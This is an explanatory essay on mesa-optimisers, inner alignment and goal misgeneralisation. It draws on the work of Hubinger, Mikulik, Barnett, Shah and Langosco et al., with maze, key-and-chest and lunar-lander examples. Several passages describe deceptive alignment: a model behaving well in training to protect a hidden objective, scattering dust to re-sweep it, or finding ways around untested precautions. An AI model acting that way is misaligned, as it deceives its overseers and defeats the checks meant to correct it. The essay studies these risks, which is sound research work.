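# Does a mesa-optimiser have to be an optimiser? Two ways of describing learned goals and misgeneralisation

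## What is a mesa-optimiser?

In AI safety research, a mesa-optimiser is a trained model that itself carries out optimisation, meaning that it searches possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on some objective. That objective may differ from the one its developers used to train it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term in a theoretical paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They chose "mesa" as a Greek opposite to "meta" because a meta-optimiser sits one level above the optimiser it tunes, while a mesa-optimiser sits one level below the process that produced it. The worry is that a model could perform well throughout training and afterwards work skilfully towards something nobody intended. Researchers have argued ever since over whether the term "optimiser" is needed to describe that worry.

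### Training as a search

A neural network is a large function with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Developers choose a score meant to capture what they want from the network, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights to improve that score. The usual algorithm, gradient descent, runs the network on some examples, calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the score, moves all the weights slightly in the direction that improves it, and repeats. This is in effect a search through all possible settings of the weights for ones that score better. Hubinger and colleagues call the learning algorithm the "base optimiser" and the score it uses the "base objective". In reinforcement learning, where an agent acts in an environment and receives rewards, the base objective is generally the reward the agent can expect to collect.

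The base objective affects a model only through training. Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote the paper, emphasises this in *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019). In a standard set-up, the agent's policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, has no access to the reward. The training algorithm uses the reward between actions to update the weights. Once the developers freeze the weights, the reward no longer influences what the agent does.

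Training also covers only some of the situations a model will encounter. Distributional shift is the difference between the situations in training and those that come later, as when developers train a robot in simulation and then use it in a real building. Some shift is almost unavoidable. Hubinger, interviewed by Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP in February 2021, observed that even the advancing date changes a model's surroundings. He argued that continuing to train a model after release does not remove the problem, because the model has to respond to each new case before anyone can correct it.

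### The definition and its three requirements

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A mesa-optimiser is a learned model that fits this definition, and its mesa-objective is the objective it uses in its search.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* allows the candidates an optimiser searches through to be outputs, policies, plans, strategies "or similar". A chess program's candidates are moves and the lines of play that follow from them. A learning algorithm's candidates are settings of the weights, so the base optimiser is an optimiser under the same definition.

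Search is the more restrictive requirement. The system has to look for high-scoring candidates, and what it finds has to influence what it does. A table that stores a separate answer for every input doesn't search, and Hubinger and colleagues say that such a model will never be a mesa-optimiser. A network could also play noughts and crosses perfectly by learning a few simple rules, without ever comparing moves. TreeQN, by contrast, is a game-playing agent that does search. It predicts where sequences of actions would lead and uses the predictions to value its available actions. Its designers built in that planning, but Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently flexible network could learn something like it without being designed to.

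On AXRP, Hubinger was fairly generous about how much search a system must do to count as an optimiser. He said that people do not compare all their options every time they move a muscle, and that much of what they do is habitual. But they sometimes compare strategies and revise their habits accordingly, and he was content to call that search.

Finally, the objective has to exist inside the system as something the search uses. Filan gave Hubinger the example of a maze-solving program with misleading names. Its "utility" variable measures the length of a path, and its "maximiser" function, through a programmer's carelessness, minimises that variable. The program therefore finds short paths. Hubinger replied that its real objective is the negative of the variable called "utility". On this view, the objective is whatever quantity steers the selection, so somebody who read the labels inside a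 model without following the computation could get the objective backwards.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines a mesa-optimiser as a neural network that runs an optimisation algorithm, not a separate agent inside the network. If training produces one, it does so because search helped with the task, not because gradient descent decided to create it. The paper gives reasons to expect this more often as tasks become more varied.

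### Optimised for something, or optimising for something

A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched through possible designs for one that would, but the cap itself does no searching. Hubinger and colleagues use this example to distinguish a system's purpose, which is what it is optimised to do, from its goal, if it has one, which is what it optimises for. Every AI system has a purpose in this sense. For example, training optimises an image classifier for low error, but the classifier does not generally perform any optimisation when it classifies a picture.

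The cap comes from Filan's post *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, which credits the example to Abram Demski. Filan was arguing against a family of definitions on which a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or behaved randomly. A screwed-on lid meets these definitions because it keeps much more water in the bottle. Filan did not find this example entirely compelling, because a defender could reply that it is simpler to describe the lid as a rigid object than as an optimiser. He therefore added a more complicated example, his liver. Without it he would die and earn no money, and given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to think of anything else his liver could do that would make him richer. It still seems wrong to say that his liver is optimising his bank balance. Its effect on his income is explained well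 enough by the fact that it evolved as part of an animal that survives and reproduces.

Mikulik draws two lessons in *Utility ≠ Reward*. A system optimised for an objective may pursue no objective at all, as with the cap. If a system does pursue one, the process that shaped it does not determine which one. His example is humans, who are good at replicating but mostly do not care about replication as such.

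### Why the authors look inside

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by the algorithm a system runs rather than by its inputs and outputs. This choice may seem odd, since gradient descent mostly selects on behaviour and researchers can see little of what happens inside a network. Filan raised roughly this objection with Hubinger on AXRP, asking whether a behavioural definition would be easier to work with.

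Hubinger replied that a model's behaviour in training leaves too much undetermined. A model that searches for good actions and one that applies heuristics, learned rules that map situations to actions without comparing candidates, can give the same outputs on every training example but different outputs on new ones. Since both get the same score, which one training produces depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to arrive at some networks rather than others that score equally well. The standard example is a preference for simple networks. Because such a preference concerns how a network works inside, estimating how likely training is to yield an optimiser requires some idea of what an optimiser looks like internally and how simple it is.

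Filan had a more practical reason. He thought part of the point of a definition is to let people recognise a dangerous optimiser before they run it, which they can't do with a test that requires watching its behaviour.

The 2019 definition makes clear that whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal mechanism, but it is much less clear about which mechanisms qualify. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged at the time that no general and precise definition of "optimiser" existed, and that it would be hard to tell whether a given model was one with the interpretability tools then available. Filan later wrote, in a review of his own post, that as far as he knew nobody had developed a mechanism-based definition that avoided his counterexamples.

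### Mesa-objective and behavioural objective

Even from outside a system, we can describe its behavioural objective, which Hubinger and colleagues define as the objective that its behaviour appears to maximise. They propose to identify this with whatever perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning is a technique for inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. The paper originally presented this as the more formal version of the idea, but Mikulik later agreed in a comment that "more formally" should not have been there.

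Arguably everything has a behavioural objective, even a brick. We can always define a function that equals 1 if the system does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise, and the system will maximise it, but we can't use this objective to predict anything. A behavioural objective becomes useful when a short description, such as "wins the game", covers a lot of behaviour.

But a useful behavioural objective does not prove that a system has a mesa-objective. On AXRP, Hubinger gave the example of OpenAI Five, a set of agents that OpenAI trained to play the team video game Dota 2 at a professional level. The agents look as though they are trying to win. Hubinger guessed that they consist largely of heuristics and do little search, and that they look purposeful because training kept the heuristics that won games. People see that developers trained a system to win and that it plays as if to win, and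 conclude that winning is its internal objective. Hubinger thought this inference was "potentially fraught with errors".

In a true mesa-optimiser the two objectives should more or less coincide, because the search produces the behaviour. The difference matters for prediction. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimiser under distributional shift to keep serving its mesa-objective more reliably than the base objective, because it computes its actions directly from the mesa-objective. Mikulik defended the distinction more cautiously. He wrote that if you know a system uses an internal evaluation of some quantity, you at least know that the description will fail where the evaluation stops connecting properly with the rest of the system. He granted that if an agent's learned picture of its environment fails in new surroundings, the agent may behave in ways you could not predict from its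 mesa-objective.

### Inner and outer alignment

With these terms in hand, things can go wrong in two places. The base objective may fail to capture what the developers intended, and closing that gap is the outer alignment problem. Or the mesa-objective may fail to match the base objective, and closing that gap is the inner alignment problem. Hubinger and colleagues write the relation between the two objectives as follows, on the simplifying assumption that the mesa-optimiser finds the best possible policy for its own objective:

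$$\theta^* = \operatorname{arg\,max}_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \operatorname{arg\,max}_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

Here θ is the model's parameters and π_θ is the policy the model follows with those parameters. On the left, training selects the parameters whose policy does best by the base objective. On the right, the model selects the policy that does best by its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective does not appear on the left, so training affects it only through the policy. Two mesa-objectives that lead to the same actions on the training data therefore receive the same score, even if they would lead to very different actions elsewhere.

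People soon began to use "inner alignment" more loosely, for any case in which a model's abilities carry over to new situations but its objective does not. In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Hubinger (2020) tried to reverse this by keeping "inner alignment" for mesa-optimisers and calling the wider problem "objective robustness". In his usage, a model that runs no search may or may not be objective robust, but inner alignment does not apply to it.

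### The maze with red doors

The paper's main illustration is an agent that learns to get through mazes. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and in every training maze the doors happen to be red. Compare the intended objective with another that fits equally well:

- $O_{\text{base}}$ = 1 if the agent reached a door, 0 otherwise
- $O_{\text{alt}}$ = 1 if the agent reached something red, 0 otherwise

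These two objectives are equivalent on the training mazes, so further training there would not favour either one. If the agent is then put in mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may still go reliably to the door. *Risks from Learned Optimization* calls this robust alignment: the mesa-objective agrees with the base objective across different distributions. The agent may instead go reliably to the red objects. This is pseudo-alignment, where the objectives agree on the training data but not on new data. The agent may also stop behaving competently, which the paper mentions only in a footnote and Mikulik illustrates with an agent that twitches or walks into walls.

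The agent that walks into walls has failed in a familiar way and will not get very far, but the one that heads for red objects is still as good at mazes as before. "Risks from Learned Optimization" describes pseudo-alignment as dangerous because a more capable system can pursue the wrong objective more effectively.

A few blue doors in training would resolve this ambiguity. Another of the paper's examples is harder to resolve. Pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the base objective counts only whether the lamp is lit. A model that maximises button presses and a model that maximises lamplight will both press the button as often as they can. The training data contain evidence that the reward comes from the lamp, because it arrives after the delay, but training selects on behaviour, and the two models behave the same way.

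Pseudo-alignment can arise in several ways, which "Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrates with a cleaning robot. If the robot's objective is to sweep a dusty floor as many times as possible, it will clean well in training, but later, given the chance, it will scatter the dust so that it can sweep it up again. Another robot might aim to minimise the amount of stuff in existence and mistakenly believe that the dirt it removes is destroyed. It will also clean well until it learns that the dirt still exists, so a better understanding of the world triggers the bad behaviour. The paper presents deceptive alignment as the most worrying case, in which a model acts on the base objective during training because doing so protects its own objective from modification.

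### Evolution as an analogy

Hubinger and colleagues give evolution as an example of something like this having already happened. In their analogy, evolution is the base optimiser. To a first approximation, it selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, meaning success in passing on genes, including those shared with relatives. Most of its products, such as plants, just carry out heuristics that evolution selected in advance. Human brains also pursue goals, which lets people do things that are entirely new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers. Those goals are mostly not genetic fitness. People care about food, company and sex, which correlated with reproduction in the ancestral environment, and some people decide not to have children. Mikulik adds that if people cared about replication directly, donating sperm and eggs would be far more popular than it is.

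In a footnote, *Risks from Learned Optimization* offers the evolution analogy as an evocative picture and, to some extent, an existence proof. It says that the real situation is more complicated and that the analogy is not expected "to live up to intense scrutiny". Hubinger was more cautious on AXRP, where he said that humans are not machine learning models and called them a "relatively non-central" example of mesa-optimisation, useful mainly because no other training process has produced anything so capable. Other researchers doubt that humans meet the 2019 definition.

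### What the definition assumes

Another footnote in the paper matters more for later work. Hubinger and colleagues are ultimately worried about optimisation towards a coherent and unsafe objective. They assume that a model that searches has enough structure for us to expect a coherent objective. They call this assumption reasonable, but say it is unclear "both whether search is necessary and whether it is sufficient".

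Defining mesa-optimisers by search could cause two problems. A model might search through plans and still have no stable objective to align. Models that don't search could also do the same harm as those that do, and anyone looking only for mesa-optimisers would miss them. Hubinger accepted in 2021 that the definition need not cover every model we should worry about. Mikulik went further. In *Utility ≠ Reward* he reads "optimiser" as a metaphor for being goal-directed. In a later comment he was "happy to drop" the claim that optimisation describes such agents well, but he wanted to keep the claim that a system's goals can differ from the reward that shaped it.

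In the maze, an agent that walks to red objects might be comparing routes and choosing those that end at something red, or it might have learned a rule for turning towards red whenever red comes into view. Both agents end up beside the wrong object, but "Risks from Learned Optimization" defines "pseudo-aligned" so that it applies only to the agent that searches. It remains an open question whether a system with no internal search can pursue the wrong thing with the competence that makes pseudo-alignment dangerous.

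## Can a system that does not search go wrong in the same way?

Matthew Barnett, a contributor to the Alignment Forum, argued in late 2019 that a system that does not search can go wrong in the same way as a mesa-optimiser. In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* he made two objections to the 2019 definition, which requires an internal search and an explicitly represented objective. He thought that humans, the standard example of mesa-optimisers, fail this definition. He also thought that a small network could learn the wrong goal, in the way that worries people about inner alignment, without doing any search. He suggested the term "malign generalisation" instead, for cases where a system trained on one objective does something else in use, with results so bad that we would rather it had failed completely.

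Barnett took the term from Hjalmar Wijk, who credited Paul Christiano, but its meaning changed. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2018 post by Christiano. He called a failure benign if the agent stops behaving capably, and malign if it capably pursues an unintended objective. A malign failure in this sense need not do much damage, whereas Barnett's usage requires it to be worse than useless. It's not clear that his own examples are that bad.

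### Chests and keys

Barnett had designed the environment for his argument a few months earlier. An agent moves around a maze that contains keys and chests. It picks up any key it steps onto. If it steps onto a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens and the key is used up. The agent gets a reward only for opening chests.

In training there are plenty of chests and few keys, so finding keys is nearly the whole difficulty. An agent that only heads for keys will run into chests on the way and score well. After training, the experimenter makes keys plentiful and chests scarce. An agent that has learned to open chests should now pick up a key or two and look for a chest, while one that has learned to collect keys will keep collecting them long after they stop being useful.

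Barnett first proposed this as a simple way to create a mesa-optimiser that people could study. He suggested putting the trained agent in a much larger maze and comparing it with two hand-written agents, one that collects keys as well as possible and one that opens chests as well as possible. If it behaved more like the key collector, that would be good evidence that it had learned the wrong objective. But this test compares only behaviour, and a commenter pointed out that if the agent's policy was simple enough, collecting keys might not be evidence of mesa-optimisation. By the end of the year Barnett was using the same maze to argue against the term.

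Suppose the agent is a small feedforward network, which turns the board into an action in a single pass and keeps no memory between moves. "Go to the nearest key" works well in training, so the network could learn to output a step towards the nearest key without planning a route. In many mazes it would be enough to follow a wall until a key comes into view and then walk to it. Barnett saw no reason to call a network that applies this heuristic an optimiser.

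He acknowledged that the program makes a selection at the very end, when it takes whichever action has the highest output, and that step could be called a search over a handful of moves. But an image classifier also picks its highest-scoring label, and Hubinger and colleagues do not generally count classifiers as optimisers, so they can't consistently count the key collector as one on these grounds alone.

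Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested this thought experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by training agents in a version of the maze. The agents were feedforward networks that took the game's pixels as input. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and twice as many keys as chests in the test. There, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although they could use only half of them. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it was already carrying, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. This mistake fits a rule of moving towards anything that looks like a key, though a planner with an inaccurate model of the game could make it too.

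Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a simpler grid version, again with feedforward networks. Their ordinary training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and their test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. With standard training, they had to make about 10% of the training mazes key-rich to correct the agent. The 2025 agents took in a 15-by-15 grid and still over-collected keys. This went against a commenter's early guess that the failure would be more likely if the agent could see only a five-by-five patch around itself. The commenter reasoned that an agent that saw the whole board would more easily discover the best policy, which is to visit the nearest key and then the nearest chest.

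The failure that Barnett described does occur in the kind of network he had in mind. There is less evidence for his account of the mechanism, because in this maze both teams measured what the agents did, not how they computed it. A feedforward network with several layers could in principle perform a shallow search in a single pass. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, and that goal misgeneralisation, their name for an agent staying capable while pursuing the wrong goal, can occur without it.

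### Are humans optimisers?

Popular accounts of mesa-optimisation tend to contrast humans with simpler animals. *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers*, Scott Alexander's 2022 explainer on Astral Codex Ten, describes an insect that recognises females of its species by a red dot and so mates with the Japanese flag. The insect only executes a behaviour, whereas humans are said to weigh up plans.

Barnett thought that humans are much more like the insect than this suggests, because most of the optimising we do is implicit. Wei Dai, another contributor to the forum, replied that the September 11 attackers surely searched through possible plans for ones that scored well on an objective. Barnett agreed that somebody who lists their options in a spreadsheet with the cost of each, and then picks the cheapest, meets the definition, and that terrorist organisations perhaps deliberate this way too. But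 he was talking about more typical behaviour, such as walking around, looking for food or working at a job. He guessed that a brain making a decision usually considers three or four alternatives at most, so the heuristics that suggest those alternatives have already done most of the selecting. He also doubted that the brain judges even these few against an explicit objective.

Wei Dai replied that if people's choices continually retrain their heuristics, the choosing may be the most important part, even though the heuristics directly produce most behaviour. He also didn't see why an objective stored in a neural network's connections shouldn't count as explicit. Barnett said that "explicit" meant that you could easily extract the information, and he predicted that nobody would easily extract a coherent reward function from a human brain.

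Barnett's reading is stricter than the one Hubinger gave on AXRP, where any quantity that steers the selection could be the objective. Humans count as mesa-optimisers under Hubinger's reading but not under Barnett's. Barnett concluded that if humans are dangerous without being mesa-optimisers, then danger does not require a mesa-optimiser. The conclusion follows, but the premise that humans are not mesa-optimisers depends on his reading of "explicit", which someone defending the definition need not accept.

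The argument also has a gap, even if we accept his reading. People may do little planning, yet most of the really dangerous things they do may come from that planning.

### Alice, Bob and Carol

Another commenter on the same post made this point with a story about an architect who has to build a prison for three people. Alice is obsessed with escaping. She eats, sleeps and makes friends only as far as this helps her escape, and she spends every free moment thinking up plans. Carol reads, socialises and works. She has no plan to escape, but she would walk out if she came across an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour trying to escape. For half of that hour he watches the guards and explores the grounds when he can, and for the other half he sits in his cell before going to sleep and thinks hard about how to get out.

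As a person, Bob is like Carol, since they do the same things for the same reasons 96% of the time. But the prison's architect should group him with Alice. Suppose the prison has five layers of security, each 90% reliable. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all five fail together is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000, so Carol has a 99.999% chance of staying inside. This calculation doesn't apply to Bob, because he is looking for a situation in which all five layers fail at once. Alice will probably find one sooner, but the commenter considered this a difference of degree.

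The conclusion was that explicit optimisation need only explain an appreciable part of a system's behaviour, not all of it. This seems right to me as a correction to Barnett's argument about humans, and the 2019 definition, as worded, doesn't require a system to search all the time.

But the story doesn't support Barnett's other example. The key-collecting network resembles Carol, who takes an opening but never tries to create one. If Bob needs a different kind of prison from Carol, it is because he plans.

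Rohin Shah, who wrote a research digest called the *Alignment Newsletter*, answered that the argument for risk doesn't depend on how we define a mesa-optimiser. It requires only that a system's capabilities could carry over to new situations while its objective does not. He defined "objective" using the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and goals. Shah thought the definition of a mesa-optimiser still mattered for choosing a remedy, since a tool for finding an explicit objective in a network's weights might find nothing useful in a system like Bob.

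### The lander that learned to seek red

Wei Dai had also asked for a realistic scenario of malign generalisation without mesa-optimisation. Barnett admitted that he hadn't argued this point adequately, and tried to in a second post in January 2020. The post describes what he called a switch-case agent, after the programming construct that picks one of several blocks of code depending on the value of a variable. On each pass through a loop, the agent works out which of several states the world is in and performs the actions stored for that state, without ever comparing one action with another.

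His example is based on the lunar lander, a standard practice task in which an agent fires thrusters to bring a spacecraft down on a landing pad. Suppose that what really makes a patch of ground a landing pad is that it lies between two flags, but that in training every pad also happens to be red. The agent gets its reward for landing on the pad, as usual. It might then learn something like this:

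```
repeat:
    look at the ground
    red is to the left:      left thruster 45%, right thruster 50%
    red is to the right:     left thruster 50%, right thruster 45%
    red is directly below:   both thrusters 35%
```

During training this program lands on the pad every time, and nothing in the reward counts against it. Now send it somewhere with blue pads and a red crater:

1. The crater is off to the left, so the agent classifies its situation as "red is to the left". This is correct.
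2. It fires the right thruster slightly harder than the left, which tips the craft towards the crater.
3. It goes round the loop again, making the same small correction until the crater is directly below.
4. It lowers both thrusters to 35% and comes down gently in the crater, having flown past the real pad.

The program flies as well as it did in training. From the outside, this is the same failure as that of the maze agent that walks to red objects instead of doors, and here we can read the whole program and see that it does no search.

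Barnett invented this program, so it shows what could happen, not what training produces. Langosco and colleagues found a fairly similar case in a trained agent. They trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Over 102 trials, it went for the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where it had to cross the line to get there. The agent had evidently learned more about colour than about shape. As they note, this is a failure only if the designers wanted lines, and nothing in the training mazes settled whether they did.

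Barnett described the lander as making a mistake about where the pad is. He then qualified this, saying that the agent was right about where the red ground was and that we could equally well describe it as having a goal that conflicts with ours. He thought this mattered because we expect mistakes to go away as an agent learns more about the world, and more accurate information about red ground won't bring the lander any closer to the pad. One commenter replied that if we can switch so easily between "wrong belief" and "wrong goal", perhaps both descriptions read too much into the agent.

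### Does a list of cases amount to an objective?

Hubinger was not persuaded that the switch-case agent lay outside his framework, because it sounded to him like ordinary optimisation in which a switch statement determines the objective. Barnett asked him to consider a person instructed to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. Barnett found it unnatural to describe this person as maximising the probability of being a doctor in worlds with heads and a lawyer in worlds with tails. It would be simpler to say that the person follows a rule with two cases.

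Hubinger was not worried about objectives that come in pieces. He said a switch statement is easy to understand, and most of the difficult work would still happen in the optimisation. He worried more about an objective that changes in a feedback loop with the agent's own optimising, possibly many layers deep. He thought humans seem to have objectives of this kind.

Barnett answered that an objective with enough special cases stops explaining anything. You could describe a calculator as maximising the probability of giving certain outputs, and specify those outputs by writing out its source code. That description would be true, but you would learn nothing from it that isn't in the source code.

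Barnett and Hubinger seem to have had different agents in mind. Barnett is right about the lander. "Land on red ground" summarises its behaviour well, so it has a useful behavioural objective, but it has no internal search that uses that objective, which the 2019 definition requires. The person with the coin is a better case for Hubinger. Once the coin has landed heads, they will presumably compare medical schools and think about how to pay for one, and "trying to become a doctor" will predict much that the two-case rule leaves out.

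Barnett expected people to object that only very simple agents work like the lander. So he imagined keeping the outer loop but replacing the thruster settings with powerful subroutines, such as one that proves a given theorem or one that computes the fastest route to Paris. He saw no fundamental limit to how competent such an agent could become.

But a commenter pointed out that computing the fastest route to Paris surely involves search. The commenter parodied the proposal with an agent that has two reflexes, one for pain and one for an attractive mate, and otherwise searches for the action that should lead to the most grandchildren. This agent is clearly still an optimiser despite its two reflexes.

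Barnett replied that he had never meant to rule out search altogether. He claimed that the error was in the outer loop, which picks the wrong subroutine because it relies on the wrong feature of the world, and that the search works correctly when the loop calls it. The commenter accepted that they had misread him and withdrew the objection.

This reply works, but it makes the example much less ambitious. If the loop detects red and calls the route-finder for the fastest route there, the route-finder has no fault, and inspecting it alone would not explain why the agent went to the wrong place. This is useful because it shows that misalignment can lie outside the search component. But much of the agent's competence now comes from search, and while the route-finder is running, the agent is searching for the best way to reach the wrong place. The lander does no searching but can do very little,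 and Barnett did not describe a highly capable agent that works without search.

### Is there a dangerous case?

Hubinger had said in reply to the earlier post that all the models he was most worried about do some kind of search, at least to the extent that humans do. After reading about the lander, he still thought that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk would need optimisation, though he was "pretty uncertain". Shah thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimisers in the 2019 sense, and expected malign generalisation to affect them anyway. He recommended Barnett's earlier post, but noted that Barnett had written it straight after a conversation with him, so their agreement wasn't independent evidence. Neither Hubinger nor Shah could cite a powerful system as evidence, and much of their disagreement is about whether competence on hard tasks requires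 search.

The examples are mild. Barnett acknowledged that a lander that sets down safely in the wrong crater may not sound catastrophic, and suggested imagining a lunar vehicle that drives off into the crater when it should wait for instructions. By his own definition the original lander is not malign, since most people would prefer a safe landing in the wrong place to a crash. A commenter offered ants as a borderline case. Ants find food by following one another's trails, and sometimes a group ends up walking in a circle, called a death spiral, which harms only the ants. The colony is arguably searching, but you could reproduce the spiral with ants that do no internal search.

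A simple rule can do terrible damage if somebody connects it to something dangerous enough, but that looks more like an ordinary accident, which ordinary precautions have a decent chance of stopping. A red-seeking vehicle won't look for a way around a fence unless it has learned a rule for fences. The worry about mesa-optimisers was that they would find a way around precautions their designers had never tested them against, and none of Barnett's agents without search does anything like this.

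A better answer to Wei Dai may come from a scenario of Christiano's that Hubinger described on AXRP while explaining why it isn't always possible to correct a model after it has made a mistake. Society has put AI models in charge of many different things, and one of them goes wrong because it learned a proxy. Its behaviour puts the others in situations unlike anything in their training, and some of them go wrong too. Hubinger described the first model as optimising for the wrong thing, but the cascade would work just as well if every model were following heuristics. No single model would have to outwit anybody, because the harm would come from how many models there were and how much people depended on them. This is only a scenario, but it is a realistic way for systems that don't search to do damage that we can't undo.

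Deceptive alignment is much harder to imagine without search. A model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue something else later has to take account of the consequences of its present actions. The lander has no means of doing that, and it isn't obvious how to add one without adding something very like planning.

### Three different claims

Some of the disagreement over Barnett's posts comes from running together claims of different strength. From weakest to strongest, they are:

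- Capable behaviour can generalise badly. A system that did well in training may do something skilful and unwanted in new situations.
- A system's goals can differ from the criterion that selected it. This adds that the system has goals, and that they are a source of the bad behaviour.
- The system is an optimiser. This adds that it pursues its goals by searching for whatever scores well on an objective it represents internally.

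In a comment on *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, one of the 2019 paper's co-authors, apparently Mikulik, gave up the claim about optimisers but kept the one about goals. He thought humans were not a counterexample to the claim about goals, even if they fail the definition. He regretted that the two claims had become so entangled, because when he thought about mesa-optimisation he was mostly thinking about the difference in goals.

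Shah proposed a similar set of levels. In the most general case, a model could generalise badly in any way. In the middle case, it makes sense to call the model goal-directed, and the goal we would ascribe to it by the intentional stance differs from the base objective. In the most specific case, the model contains an explicit search algorithm, an explicit model of the world and an explicit utility function. Shah thought most people who read the 2019 paper came away worried about the most specific case, and he wanted them to worry about the middle one and test their proposed solutions against it. Ideally they would also test against the most general case, but he expected most solutions to fail there and didn't think this had to rule them out. Mikulik agreed about the middle case and said he usually had it in mind when he used "mesa-optimiser", though strictly speaking he shouldn't.

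They disagreed about how much theory to give up. Shah argued that if "optimiser" doesn't even fit humans, we should go back to talking about malign generalisation until somebody comes up with a better theory. Another comment defended this as normal practice when you don't understand something well. You describe what you see, because a wrong theory will lead you to wrong conclusions about its causes. Mikulik thought that this gave up too much. He considered "optimiser" too theoretical, but he accepted "goal", and malign generalisation makes no mention of goals. He suspected that solutions would come from taking a definite view of how agents are structured.

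The key collector and the lander are good evidence for Barnett's complaint about the definition. They show that a system need not be an optimiser for its capable behaviour to generalise badly, so anyone who checks only for mesa-optimisers will miss systems like them. Whether they also have goals depends on what we mean by a goal. They do under the intentional stance, since "collects keys" and "lands on red ground" predict their behaviour well. Someone in the thread suggested redefining "mesa-optimiser" in this way, without requiring internal search. Mikulik replied that goals are more than a way of interpreting behaviour, because we can study how motivation works in the brain and we experience it ourselves. If he is right, we would have to look inside the key-collecting network to tell whether it has the goal of collecting keys or only behaves as if it did.

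## Does every competent system optimise something?

The claim that every competent system optimises something can be about what happens inside the system or only about its behaviour. On the first reading it is doubtful, since Barnett's lander flies well by following a list of three cases. On the second reading, for every competent system there is some objective that its behaviour maximises. This is certainly true, but it is also true of incompetent systems and of stones, so the difficulty is to find a version of the claim that could have been false.

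### An objective that fits everything

The proof takes one line. Let π be a policy that picks an action π(s) in each state s. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define this reward function:

$$R_\pi(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\pi(s)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A system that follows π collects the full reward at every step, whatever π is.

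Even a brick maximises some objective. For the formal construction of that objective, Hubinger and colleagues cite *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), in which Leike, Krueger and colleagues used it to show that a reward function which makes an agent behave well exists. Let H be the set of histories, meaning sequences of actions and observations, in which the agent does what its user intends. The agent receives a reward every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. As long as H isn't empty, an agent that is optimal for this reward will stay within H. Leike and colleagues didn't claim that anyone could learn such a reward from a reasonable amount of data. Replacing H with the set of histories a brick produces gives the brick's objective.

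You can't fill in R_π's reward for state s without knowing π(s), which is what you wanted to predict. From "collects keys", you can predict something about how Barnett's agent will behave in a maze that nobody has tried. To predict this from R_π, you would first have to run the agent or trace through its weights, and by then you no longer need R_π. No behaviour could count against this kind of description either, because if the agent had gone for chests instead, a different R_π would have fitted just as perfectly.

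### Inferring the objective from behaviour

Perhaps the objective we want is the one that a good method of inference would recover. Hubinger and colleagues used this idea when they defined the behavioural objective by "perfect" inverse reinforcement learning. They took it from Leike and colleagues, who used it to describe the reward-result gap, which is the difference between the reward that trains an agent and the reward that the agent's finished policy appears to optimise. Leike and colleagues gave some mundane causes for this gap, such as rewards that are too sparse or an agent that explores too little.

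We can describe an agent that explored too little as optimising the intended reward badly, or as optimising a slightly odd reward perfectly. Inverse reinforcement learning can't distinguish between these descriptions without an assumption about how rational the agent is, and calling the agent "perfect" doesn't supply one.

Armstrong and Mindermann show how bad the problem is. They split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. An observer who knows the policy π looks for pairs that satisfy p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward function whatever, some planner connects the two, because a planner could ignore its input and always output π. Among the pairs that fit are:

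- a planner that greedily takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with R_π as the reward
- a planner that outputs π regardless, with a reward of 0 everywhere
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with −R_π as the reward

Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. Doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, and an observer can often distinguish two candidate objectives by watching an optimal agent in more environments, as with the blue doors. More observation doesn't resolve the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because they assume that the observer already knows the whole policy.

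Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't rule out these silly pairs. Applying a planner to a reward function takes only a short program, so no pair that produces π can be much simpler than π itself. The silly pairs consist of π and a few short operations, so they are about as simple as possible. A sensible account of a person also has to specify which of their actions are mistakes. For any sensible pair, there is another of similar complexity with the reward reversed. It describes a person who wants the opposite of everything we thought they wanted and is systematically bad at getting it. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program, which depends on the programming language, and claim the result only for "reasonable" languages.

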